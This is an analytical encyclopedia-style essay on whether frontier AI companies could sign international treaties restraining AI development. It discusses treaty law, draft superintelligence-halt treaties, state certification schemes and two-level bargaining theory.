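# Frontier AI companies as direct parties to international restraint agreements

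## What it would mean for a company to be a party

An artificial intelligence (AI) restraint agreement is an agreement to limit, slow or stop some development or use of the technology. Proposals usually take the form of a treaty between states. Yet private companies own most of what such a treaty would regulate: the models, the large data centres, and the knowledge of how to train the next model. When a government promises another to hold AI back, it is therefore promising that some company will change its plans. States can try to secure that change by agreeing among themselves and then passing domestic laws, which is the national-law route. Alternatively, the companies can also negotiate and sign the agreement, and answer for their own conduct. The choice affects how quickly states could reach a deal and whether the deal would hold.

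Few companies are involved. A frontier AI company is one that develops models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. At the end of 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest public models. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek trail them by several months or more, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the lag may reach nine months.

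Computing power is distributed even more unevenly. The research group Epoch AI found that the United States had acquired 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78% of what the world added in the first half of 2026 (reported in 何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China's share was about 10%. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports from the same group's data that China has three of the sixty largest AI data centres. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore cover most of the frontier, but only by working through a few companies.

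### Treaties and contracts

Article 2 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as an international agreement "concluded between States in written form and governed by international law", whatever its title. It defines a party as a state that has agreed to be bound by a treaty that is in force for it.

On that definition no company can be a party to a treaty. But Article 3 preserves the legal force of agreements between states and "other subjects of international law", and the convention's rules still apply between the states that join such an agreement. International organisations are the standard example of these other subjects, and the International Trade Centre's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* points out that they have their own convention, from 1986. There is no equivalent for companies. States could still write a document for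 companies to sign, and declare that international law governs it, but it is unsettled whether a company would count as a "subject" for this purpose.

A further complication for AI is that the United States was not among the 118 states that had ratified the Vienna Convention by February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. This matters little in practice, since much of it restates customary law, which applies to states whether or not they have ratified the convention.

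A broader definition of a party is more useful for companies. Under this definition, a party is an actor that has accepted an agreement's obligations in its own name and answers for breaking them. A company is not a party if it signs a promise that nobody can hold it to, or if it is only affected by a treaty that others made.

An oil dispute shows how far a contract between a state and a company falls short of a treaty. In 1932 Iran cancelled the concession of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, a British firm later renamed Anglo-Iranian. Britain took the matter to the Council of the League of Nations, which helped the company and the Iranian government negotiate a new concession. They signed it in Tehran in April 1933, Iran's parliament ratified it, and both governments told the Council that they were satisfied. In 1951 Iran nationalised its oil industry, and Britain sued.

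Iran had accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction only for disputes about treaties that Iran accepted after September 1932. Britain therefore argued that the concession was both a contract with the company and a treaty with the British government. In the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case* (1952), the court rejected this argument and found, by nine votes to five, that it had no jurisdiction. It held that the concession was "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation". Britain was not a party to the contract, so Iran could not claim from Britain what the company owed and did not have to fulfil toward Britain its promises to the company. The League of Nations' role did not change this. The contract had its own remedy, an arbitration clause.

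The judgment interprets one phrase in one Iranian declaration, so it leaves open whether international law could ever govern a document signed by a company. One of the court's reasons also leaves some room for an AI agreement. The judges said the concession did not regulate any public matter directly concerning the two governments, whereas a cap on AI training clearly would. But that helps only if the governments also make promises to each other, because a contract between Washington and an American AI company would create no obligation to Beijing.

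Companies do hold some rights under international law, and the main example is investment arbitration. Two states promise by treaty to treat each other's investors fairly, and many such treaties let an injured investor bring a claim against the host state in its own name, without waiting for its home government to take up the cause as Britain did in 1932. If a government closed a foreign company's data centre to enforce a training cap, the company might well try such a claim. But investors do not negotiate these treaties and usually owe little under them.

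### Five degrees of participation

A call to bring AI companies "to the table" can mean at least five things, and they differ a good deal in law.

| Degree | What the company does | Who can enforce what against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted at home | Gives its own government information and opinions, but takes no part in the international talks | States enforce the treaty against each other. The home government enforces its own law against the company. |
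| Delegate or observer | Sends staff into the talks, either within a government's delegation or as observers who attend, and perhaps speak, without a vote | The same as for a company consulted at home. |
| Signatory of a pledge | Makes a public promise in its own name that no court or treaty body can enforce as such | Nobody can enforce the pledge. Any treaty alongside it binds only states. |
| Signatory of a linked agreement | Signs a second instrument, tied to a treaty between states | Signatories of the second instrument enforce it against each other by the procedures it lays down. States enforce the treaty against each other. |
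| Full party | Signs the treaty itself and accepts obligations under it alongside states | Every party, state or company, can enforce the company's obligations against it, and the company can enforce theirs, as far as the text allows. |

Only the last two make the company a party in the broader sense, and a linked agreement does so only for the second instrument.

Taking part in treaty negotiations would give a company little legal standing of its own. Under the Vienna Convention, the people who conclude a treaty represent a state, and an act by someone without that authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. A Google executive with full powers from Washington could therefore commit the United States, but this would not commit Google. A company attending as an observer would also not count towards the two-thirds majority of states by which an international conference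 normally adopts a text.

Pledges are the degree of participation that the industry knows best, from the promises companies made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. The usual model for linked agreements is the satellite organisation Intelsat. A linked agreement differs from an ordinary contract in being tied to the treaty. After the Anglo-Iranian judgment, nobody should expect a court to supply that tie, so the drafters have to specify which breaches of the linked agreement matter under the treaty and which states may complain of them.

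### When a state answers for a company

Under the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. What a private company does on the state's territory is not normally attributable to the state unless the company acts on the state's instructions or under its control. A training run ordered by a defence ministry, for example, would count as the state's own conduct.

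A state can be responsible for failing to stop a company, because that failure is the state's own conduct. The standard example is a crowd storming an embassy. The host government is responsible for leaving the building unguarded, but not for what the crowd does. In a published debate of the International Law Commission, which drafted these rules, one speaker said that the fault of officials does not turn a private person's act into an act of the state, and that one has to ask in every case exactly what the state is accused of.

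Whether a company's training run puts a state in breach of an AI treaty depends on what the state promised. If the states promise only that they will not themselves train models above some size, a company's run does not breach the treaty. If they promise not to permit such runs, each state has a duty of care to pass a law, look for violations and act on what it finds. A state that does this diligently is not in breach if a company deceives it. A promise that no such run will take place is stricter, because the state is responsible if one happens, however hard it tried to prevent it. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its own law to excuse breaking any of these promises, so a stalled bill or an unhelpful domestic court ruling is no defence.

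### One training run, five outcomes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that only states would join, led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps that a computer performs. Each state would promise not to conduct such runs or allow any entity in its jurisdiction to do so. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need prior notice to a technical body and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

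Suppose an American company declares a training run of 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, just under the cap, and inspectors approve it. The company then secretly continues the run to 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, roughly the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues estimate that 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that rate, the whole run would occupy 600 H100s for eight weeks. According to figures Liang reported, the world's largest AI data centres together hold the equivalent of about 12 million H100s, so the company's own engineers would probably know about the breach well before any foreign government did.

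**Consulted at home.** If Congress has passed a law against the run, the company has broken it, and American authorities can stop the run and impose the statutory penalty. China has no claim against the company. It can complain only against the United States, and the strength of that complaint is debatable. If Washington halts the run and reports it as soon as it finds out, as the draft requires, it can say that it never permitted the run. But the draft's first article also requires each state to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence, and the draft's definitions presume that unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. Together, these clauses let China argue that the United States is in breach simply because the run took place.

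If China is right, it can demand that the United States end the breach and make amends. Under article 60 of the Vienna Convention, it can also suspend or terminate a two-party treaty if the breach is "material", meaning that it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. In a treaty with many parties, one state can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, which fairly describes a secret lead in AI. But the procedure is slow, because the other parties have at least three months to object except in cases of special urgency, and this run takes eight weeks. A workable treaty would need something faster, and the draft provides its own dispute process and "protective actions".

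Attending the negotiations as a delegate or observer would not change the company's legal position, but it would make it harder for the company to claim that it misunderstood the cap. If the company later used a loophole, Chinese officials might also wonder whether its staff had helped create it. That would make the American defence less persuasive, though no weaker in law.

If the company has signed a pledge, exceeding the cap also breaks its own promise, and customers, staff and investors may punish it for that. A regulator might act if the promise misled buyers or shareholders, but it would be enforcing the law on deception rather than the cap. If a treaty exists alongside the pledge, the pledge doesn't change the position between the two governments. If there is only the pledge, no state has broken a promise, so China can protest but can't accuse the other government of a breach.

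A frontier company could become a party by signing a second agreement, linked to the treaty, between the frontier companies and the treaty's technical body. This agreement would contain the cap, so a company that exceeded it would breach its own obligation. The technical body could take the company to arbitration and seek the remedies listed in the agreement, perhaps a fixed payment, deletion of the model, or a period without new chips. China could act only through the technical body, unless it had also signed or the text gave it a right to complain. A rival company that had signed might have a claim. The United States would remain answerable only for its own diligence. Enforcing an arbitral award against an unwilling company would require a national court, which would often be American.

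If the company is a **full party**, it has broken the treaty itself, and China can complain to it directly. Washington also remains responsible, because its own promise not to permit such runs still stands. The treaty would have to supply almost all the rules and procedures for dealing with the company, because general international law provides so few. Article 60 deals with breaches by states, and the International Law Commission explained in its commentary that the rules on state responsibility do not cover the responsibility of non-state entities.

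If drafters copied article 60 and extended it to companies, a material breach by one company could entitle every government to suspend its own obligations. It would be safer to confine the consequences of a company's breach to that company, through fines or the loss of chips, and to reserve suspension for breaches by states. The company would also gain rights. It could accuse a competitor, or China, of exceeding the cap, and it might claim a right to withdraw, as states often can, unless the agreement ruled this out. A company that withdrew would still have to obey any law its home state had passed to implement the agreement.

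## Draft AI treaties and the place they give to companies

*The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) argued that technology companies should sign international AI agreements alongside states. Ian Bremmer is a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman was running the AI company Inflection AI when *Foreign Affairs* published the essay. Two later draft treaties admit only states as parties. Another proposal from 2023 would have an international body certify states, which would then regulate their own companies.

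### The case for company signatures

Bremmer and Suleyman's argument has six steps:

1. Outside China, a handful of companies decide what AI models can do, who may use them and where.
2. These companies guard their algorithms and computing power closely, so governments neither understand nor control the technology.
3. Governments are unlikely to catch up in time. The European Union's main digital laws took a decade or more, and AI moves faster than social media did.
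4. The companies therefore hold a kind of sovereignty over the digital spaces they have built. Bremmer and Suleyman call the resulting order "technopolar".
5. Rules that leave out the actors with real power over AI will fail, and one gap is enough, because a single dangerous model can do harm everywhere.
6. Companies should therefore be "parties to international summits and signatories to any agreements on AI".

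They add that companies should not have the same rights as states, that governments should keep a final veto, and that some decisions should exclude companies altogether. Scientists, trade unions and civil society groups should also have seats. They expect that involving companies from the start would reduce the need for costly and hostile regulation later.

The weak point in the argument is the step from companies having power to companies signing agreements. A company can have to obey an agreement it took no part in negotiating, as banks do. Bremmer and Suleyman's own model shows this. They propose a Geotechnology Stability Board that would deal directly with the largest AI companies, much as financial authorities deal with the largest banks. It is modelled on the Financial Stability Board, whose members are central banks, finance ministries and regulators. The banks themselves are not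 members. The essay's other two institutions are a scientific panel and an arrangement between the United States and China to control chips and data centres, and neither has an obvious place for a company's signature. The essay also does not specify what document the companies would sign or what would happen if they broke it.

The argument is also weaker for China than for the United States, the two countries that matter most. Bremmer and Suleyman exempt China from their first step because it has already integrated its technology companies into the state. A Chinese company's signature would therefore mostly repeat its government's consent, whereas an American company's would add a separate one. Bremmer returned to the subject in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs Big Tech is the wrong question*, which introduced a follow-up essay on the merging of corporate and state power. If they are also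 merging in the United States, a seat for American companies would partly represent the same interests twice.

Their essay is also about governing AI in general, which they want to do without stifling innovation. A restraint agreement would require a company to give up its next product, and a company willing to sign safety rules might well refuse to do that.

### Two treaties for states only

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Their draft treaty puts the United States and China on an executive council where each has a veto. A technical body below the council manages the limits and collects the evidence. Companies appear only as entities within a state's jurisdiction, but the states' duties would affect almost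 everything a frontier company does.

| What each state must do | What this would mean for a company |
|---|---|
| Ban new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and report those above 10<sup>22</sup> for approval | It could not train a new frontier model. For smaller runs it would have to open its code and data to review and use only approved techniques. |
| Ban further training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on models that predate the treaty | It could go on selling its existing models but could not improve them much. |
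| Within 120 days, place every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored facility | It would keep its chips, but inspectors would watch how it used them, and it would need approval to move them. |
| Track chip production, and normally refuse sales to states outside the treaty | Chip makers would lose customers in those states and have to account for each chip they made. |
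| Restrict research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips | Research staff would have to stop some of their work and let officials monitor the rest. |
| Help to verify the research limits | Staff could face interviews, and American and Chinese auditors could work inside former AI laboratories. |

The chip rules are based on how quickly a large data centre could break the cap. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, while 100,000 would need less than three hours. Monthly inspections would be useless against the larger facility, so the draft provides for continuous monitoring. This could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use, and re-running declared work to check the declaration. If the technical body cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must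 switch them off.

The research limits have a similar logic. Each year, better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to about a third. If that continued for two years, a run at the cap would achieve what had initially taken nine times as much computing. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which they think is few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

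Companies could ask the technical body to clarify or move the boundaries of restricted research, and other states could not obtain a company's models without permission. But companies would have no vote, and only states could start a dispute.

A second text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, comes from the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for halting superintelligence. It has the same training limits and also admits only states, but it would distribute power differently. Every state would have a vote in a general conference. A 15-member council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states would decide most matters by majority.

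An American company would have reasons to care which draft governments chose. Under the MIRI draft, Washington could veto any lasting change to the limits, but under the annotated draft it could be outvoted. On trade secrets, the company would prefer the annotated draft, because the international agency would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. MIRI's technical body would pass everything it received to both Washington and Beijing. Inspectors could not carry data out of the building, but a company might reasonably doubt that this rule would protect ideas they could remember. In both cases, the company would have to rely on its own government to raise its concerns.

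The MIRI draft accommodates Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips but cannot easily join as a state because its status is disputed. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and they suggest a similar arrangement for AI. This is close to a linked agreement, but they do not propose one for companies, although they write that ending the race would require coordination "encompassing all relevant companies and governments". Nothing in their design would prevent the technical body from also signing inspection agreements with a few companies.

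### Certifying states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) tries to give companies a reason to support international rules without making them parties. Two of its twelve authors worked at Microsoft. The paper proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, "not firms or AI projects".

The organisation would set minimum standards, and each state would write them into its own law. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, a state would license companies that train large models, data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and the development and release of models trained with more than, say, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. International auditors would check whether the state had passed the necessary laws and could enforce them. Certified states would refuse to import products that relied on AI from an uncertified state,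 and they could stop selling it chips.

The model is civil aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well states supervise their airlines. If American regulators find that a country falls short of ICAO standards, they can bar that country's airlines from the United States. An airline with excellent aircraft can therefore lose its American routes because its government supervises poorly, which gives it a reason to want better supervision. An AI company in an uncertified state would be in the same position and might lobby for regulation.

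Trager and colleagues would go further and make these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Governments usually need political will to punish a violator, and each would rather leave the job to someone else. Under this rule, enforcement would happen by default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it.

The incentive would work best on a company in a small country that needs foreign customers. It would be much weaker for frontier companies, because the United States is both their home and one of their largest markets. If Washington refused certification, they would lose sales abroad but keep their domestic business, and they might expect Washington to retaliate on their behalf. Trager and colleagues accept that the system could unravel if a few key markets left, and that software is harder to control than physical goods. Their proposal also leaves out AI that states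 build for military and intelligence purposes.

Certification is also difficult to use for restraint. Under this proposal, a company needs a licence at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, whereas under MIRI's it must stop training at that point. Governments could write a cap into the certification standards, but a company would then have to give up its next model to keep its foreign customers. It would support the cap only if those customers were worth more than the model, or if it expected the cap to hold back its rivals too.

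Trager and colleagues leave open whether companies would help run the organisation. If it were a public-private partnership, companies could sit on its governing body, as they do at Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Another precedent is the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. It divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power, so that business interests cannot outvote the rest.

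Interest in a formal role for companies has grown. In 2026, AI executives offered the G7 governments a plan for international standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* recommended that the governments accept the offer but add rules on how companies use their control of models and computing power, and audits to check their conduct. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reported that corporate leaders were already "sitting at the table" at that summer's international meetings.

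### What a seat would add

The most common reason for including companies is their expertise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* notes that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do. A restraint agreement would need that knowledge constantly. For example, the technical body MIRI proposes would have to keep a list of permitted training techniques and revise the computing limits, for which Scher and colleagues describe their own figures as guesses.

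Governments can obtain companies' expertise without making them parties to a treaty. The aviation agency draws on industry through technical panels, and a state can hire engineers or require disclosure by law. A company negotiating for itself also has a reason to withhold the facts that would most help the other side. Companies' expertise is therefore a reason to consult them closely, but it does little to show that they should be parties.

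Companies' control of chips, models and staff matters more than their advice, because their cooperation is harder to replace. The MIRI draft allows 120 days for registering chips, and officials would depend heavily on company declarations, sales records and interviews with technicians during that time. A hostile company could slow registration without openly breaking the law. But companies' control rests on national law. A legislature can authorise officials to close a data centre, and Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could take chips for public use if it paid compensation. Control therefore gives companies bargaining power but no right to a seat. A government in a hurry might still prefer to buy their cooperation with a contract.

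### What a seat could cost

Bremmer and Suleyman concede that technology companies may draw no legitimacy from democracy or a social contract. A cap on AI would affect people everywhere, while a company's directors answer mainly to its owners. Voting chambers like those of the Forest Stewardship Council would limit the companies' weight, but the three leading developers are all American, so giving them seats would give the American side four signatures, including the government's. China would probably demand seats for its own companies, and states without a frontier company would have even less influence.

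Signing might also help a company to resist its own regulator. If OpenAI signed the same text as the United States, it could argue that any stricter American law broke the agreement. A clause preserving each state's power to regulate would defeat this argument in law, and the Anglo-Iranian judgment shows that a contract with a government does not make a company the equal of a state. The political objection to treating companies as equals is harder to remove. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) describes governments pursuing "digital sovereignty" in response to claims that technology companies now wield state-like power, which gives some reason to expect that governments would resent having to negotiate with companies on those terms.

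Companies would have a clear conflict of interest, since they would be helping to write limits on their own business. Trager and colleagues call industry capture of standards bodies an ever-present concern, and the Council on Foreign Relations warns that companies could set standards that pre-empt government rules. Bremmer and Suleyman tell governments to guard against capture but say little about how to do so.

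According to *More than 1200 AI experts call for framework to manage pace*, more than 1,200 staff of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the American government to support an international framework that would allow a slowdown. A company that fears its rivals may sincerely want a limit that binds them all, but it would still have reason to prefer the version that hurt its rivals most. Signing a general appeal is also much easier than accepting a particular cap.

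Any list of company parties would also leave out companies that do not exist yet. Established developers could agree to licensing costs that they can easily afford but newcomers cannot. They could also favour rules against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which compete with their paid services. Bremmer and Suleyman reply that a direct line between an international body and the largest companies would improve enforcement, to everyone's benefit. They may be right, but they do not address who would write the rules.

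Excluding companies from the negotiations would not stop a treaty from protecting them against new competitors. The MIRI draft lets existing models stay in use but forbids anyone to train a new one above the cap. It puts the number of models already above the cap by mid-2025 at between 50 and 100. The owners of those models would keep a product that no newcomer could legally match. The access to computing power that Brookings wants for application developers would help smaller businesses build on existing models, but not train competing ones.

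### The case against any treaty

McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that the United States should refuse any binding limits on its AI industry. Their objections apply whether or not companies sign. They write that people within a single country cannot agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means, so rival powers have little hope of doing so. Checking compliance would probably require deep access to models, data and proprietary code, which companies and governments are unlikely to grant. They also argue that states cheat when their security is at stake, so a treaty would hold back the United States while authoritarian rivals caught up.

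The disagreement over values is not much of an obstacle to a cap on computing, since American and Chinese inspectors can count operations without agreeing on what AI should be like. Access is a more serious problem. The MIRI draft requires access that McBride and Thierer think nobody will give, including all the code and data for any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. A company's signature could help, because a company that had consented to inspection would find it harder to fight inspectors in court, but signatures from American companies would not give inspectors access to data centres in China.

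Scher and colleagues share much of this distrust. They estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. They assume that each side will spy on the other, and their draft protects whistleblowers and allows inspections of suspected secret sites. However, those inspections need the consensus of the executive council, which initially consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The annotated draft avoids this by requiring only a majority of its larger council.

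The remaining dispute is over how long AI will depend on scarce hardware. McBride and Thierer contrast AI with nuclear weapons, whose scarce and expensive components make monitoring possible, and they expect the cost of training advanced AI to fall quickly. Scher and colleagues reply that one company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. They also fear cheaper training, so they would restrict research. If training does become much cheaper, many more companies will be able to break a cap, and an agreement signed only by today's few leaders will cover a smaller share of them.

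## How governments bargain with each other and with their own companies

Even when only states can sign a treaty, each government has to satisfy foreign governments and powerful groups at home at the same time. Political scientists call this two-level bargaining. The classic account, Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), describes each leader as playing at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with legislators, ministries, interest groups and the leader's own advisers. A concession that secures agreement at one table may be strongly opposed by people at the other.

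Robert Putnam's main example is the 1978 Bonn economic summit. West Germany promised a stimulus worth 1% of national output, Japan promised to aim for 7% growth, and the United States promised to lift price controls on its oil by the end of 1980. They kept almost all of these promises. Putnam found that a powerful minority within each government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding but could not get it past domestic opponents. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, resisted in public and "let himself be pushed" into a stimulus he privately favoured. A president who wanted to restrain American AI companies but lacked the votes in Congress might find Chinese demands useful in the same way.

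### Ratification and win-sets

Putnam calls the talks between governments Level I and the decision within each country Level II. The levels overlap because negotiators try to anticipate what their own side will accept. He defines ratification broadly, as any domestic process, formal or informal, that is needed to "endorse or implement" the agreement. A vote in the US Senate counts, and so does trade unions' cooperation with an austerity programme that their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). If the unions refuse, ratification has failed. AI companies can therefore take part in ratifying a treaty that they have no right to sign. If they stall the registration of their chips, the treaty is only half ratified, even if the Senate has approved it.

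A country's win-set is the set of possible deals that the groups whose consent is needed at home would accept. Because any amendment reopens the talks, these groups must accept or reject a fixed text, so they compare it with having no deal rather than with the deal they would have written. A group that would do well without an agreement will accept few agreements. A frontier AI company that expects to stay ahead is in that position, and so is its government. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that states' incentives to enter an agreement may depend heavily on the gap in capabilities between the leading state and the next. The larger the American lead, the less the United States loses if talks fail.

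The United States can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the Senate approves, so 34 of the 100 senators can block it. A president can avoid that vote by making an executive agreement instead, but would usually still need Congress to pass a law to bind the companies.

A large win-set makes a deal easier to reach, but it also lets the other side ask for more. Suppose two countries are dividing a fixed gain, and one of them tightens its ratification rule. The deals that were worst for that country drop out of its win-set, so any agreement will probably suit it better. If it tightens the rule again, the two countries' win-sets may no longer overlap, which would make a deal impossible.

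The economist Thomas Schelling had made this argument decades earlier. His *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) treated bargaining as a contest over what each side expects the other to do. He later wrote, in a passage that Putnam quotes, that a negotiator's power often rests on "a manifest inability to make concessions and meet demands". The claim that domestic constraints bring gains in international negotiations is now known as the Schelling conjecture. American negotiators used this tactic in the 1970s, repeatedly warning Panama that a new canal treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. Schelling also warned that the tactic could end in stalemate.

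A small win-set also raises the risk of what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a government makes a promise in good faith and then cannot get it ratified. In the trade talks of the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. A government that fears this from the other side will demand better terms to offset the risk. Ideally, a negotiator convinces the other side that the proposed deal will pass at home but a slightly worse one will not.

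Negotiators can also enlarge a win-set with side payments, which are concessions to people who would otherwise say no. Putnam argues that these should go to people who might change their minds, even if the country would gain more from something else. The Carter White House offered wavering senators public works projects to get the canal treaty through. Environmental treaties raise a similar problem, because every country shares the benefit of lower pollution but pays for its own cuts. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) concludes that countries need either carrots, such as transfers and subsidies, or sticks, such as taxes and quotas. With AI, much of the cost of restraint would fall on a few companies, and Putnam expects groups with such concentrated costs to have special influence over ratification.

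### Influence and vetoes

A company with a veto can stop a deal that a merely influential company could only make harder to ratify. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines a veto player as an actor whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Change is harder when there are more veto players, when their positions are further apart, and when each is more united internally. Tsebelis mainly counts presidents, legislative chambers and parties, but accepts that a powerful interest group can be a veto player in its own field. In some European countries, for example, the government sets wages only with the agreement of representatives of workers and employers. This makes wage policy harder to change, but also makes the result more stable, because everyone involved has approved it.

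The effect of adding veto players depends on their positions, not just their number. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) shows that an extra veto player changes nothing if its position lies between those of existing ones, in which case it is "absorbed". An extra player with a more extreme position can leave no change that everyone would accept. Eight companies that would accept anything both governments accept would therefore be no obstacle, but one very reluctant company could block any agreement.

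A seat in the negotiations gives a company a veto only if the treaty cannot take effect without its consent. If governments can proceed without OpenAI, a seat gives it access and perhaps some influence. OpenAI may already have something close to a veto through its allies in the Senate or its control of what inspectors need to see, in which case a seat would mostly make that power visible.

Joining the negotiations can weaken a company by making its position visible. A lobbyist can assure the public that the company supports restraint while warning senators that any particular cap would be ruinous. At the negotiating table, the company would have to say what cap it could accept, in front of both governments and its competitors. Funding a campaign against that cap six months later would then be awkward.

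American trade policy offers a way to get some of this effect without giving companies a veto. After the dispute over the American Selling Price, a 1974 law guaranteed that Congress would vote on trade deals without amending them. The law also set up private-sector committees to advise the negotiators. In Putnam's account, the committees in effect co-opted interest groups by exposing them directly to the implications of their own demands. This did not require committee members to sign the resulting agreement.

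### What later studies found

The evidence for the Schelling conjecture is mixed. Some of the strongest support comes from IMF loans, which often require unpopular reforms. *International negotiations in the shadow of national elections* found that the IMF demanded milder labour-market reforms in loans negotiated within six months before a democratic election. *International negotiations and domestic politics*, which covers loans from 1980 to 2000, found that democracies with stronger labour movements received less intrusive labour conditions. In trade, a study co-written by Meunier attributes the European Union's frequent successes against the United States to the institutions that constrain EU negotiators.

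*Nash versus Schelling?*, by Bailer and Schneider, however, tested the conjecture on routine European Union lawmaking, using 66 proposals before the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. They measured how far each government's parliament could constrain it, how divided the government and parliament were, and whether the government had made threats. None of these measures significantly improved on the predictions of a standard bargaining model that ignored domestic constraints.

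Johansson, in *Negotiations as Usual*, thinks this test missed the political pressure on governments, which changes from one law to the next while the strength of a parliament barely does. Governments also do not ratify ordinary EU laws, so they cannot credibly threaten to withhold ratification. Johansson interviewed 36 negotiators and surveyed 249, and found that those who often told their colleagues about constraints at home had a reputation for greater influence. The effect was stronger where decisions had to be unanimous, but it did not appear for small states, and negotiators with a reputation for influence do not necessarily get better deals.

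An agreement between the United States and China would resemble a unanimous decision more than routine EU lawmaking, because either government could refuse it and each would have to secure support at home. That is some reason to expect domestic constraints to matter, but both sides might have them. Tarar (2001) modelled this case in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* because earlier models had generally constrained only one negotiator. In his model, the advantage depends on how tight both sides' constraints are.

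Constraints can also backfire. Hawkish leaders can more credibly threaten to walk away, but *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) presents a model in which this can lead them to reject deals that would benefit both sides. *Untied Hands* (Reiter, 2025) argues that states prefer not to tie their own hands when making threats, because they want to be able to back out of a war. Reiter is writing about military crises, but a president might be similarly reluctant to give AI companies a veto just to look tougher to Beijing.

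All these studies examine governments constrained by voters, legislatures or organised labour. They show that domestic opposition sometimes helps a government negotiate better terms, but they do not test what happens when the opponents also sign the agreement.

### AI companies at home, abroad and across borders

A company can turn its own interest into its government's negotiating position. In 1999 Belgium, France and the Netherlands opposed an EU plan to allow vegetable fats other than cocoa butter in chocolate. The three governments made some consumer-friendly arguments, but Bailer and Schneider note that manufacturers in continental Europe also wanted to avoid British competition. The lobbying only partly succeeded, because the final law allowed the fats if they came from developing countries, and British and Irish manufacturers kept an exemption for their milk chocolate. An American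 AI company could similarly persuade Washington to defend a loophole in talks with China without taking part in the talks itself.

If the company negotiates abroad in its own name, foreign governments can ask it directly what it would accept, which could prevent mistakes. Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn usually misjudged politics in the other countries, and that most American officials did not understand Schmidt's strategy. But a company also has a reason to exaggerate its reluctance, since a negotiator who appears unable to concede much may get better terms. Asking it for evidence, such as its contracts and training plans, would be more useful than asking for its opinion.

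A company can also work across borders. Putnam mentions mining corporations whose home and host governments both consulted them privately about the same concession. In 1977 an IMF negotiator went directly to Italian unions and left-wing parties, then redesigned a loan programme around long-term investment to win them over. Chinese officials could court American AI companies in the same way, perhaps by offering access to the Chinese market. American and Chinese companies might even agree on a limit and press both governments to adopt it.

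*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing exercises in which players on the Chinese government team approached American companies about AI safety. Such contacts could easily cause trouble for a real company. Putnam expects foreign pressure to provoke a backlash more often when it comes from a perceived adversary, and senators might stop listening to a company that seemed to be promoting Beijing's terms.

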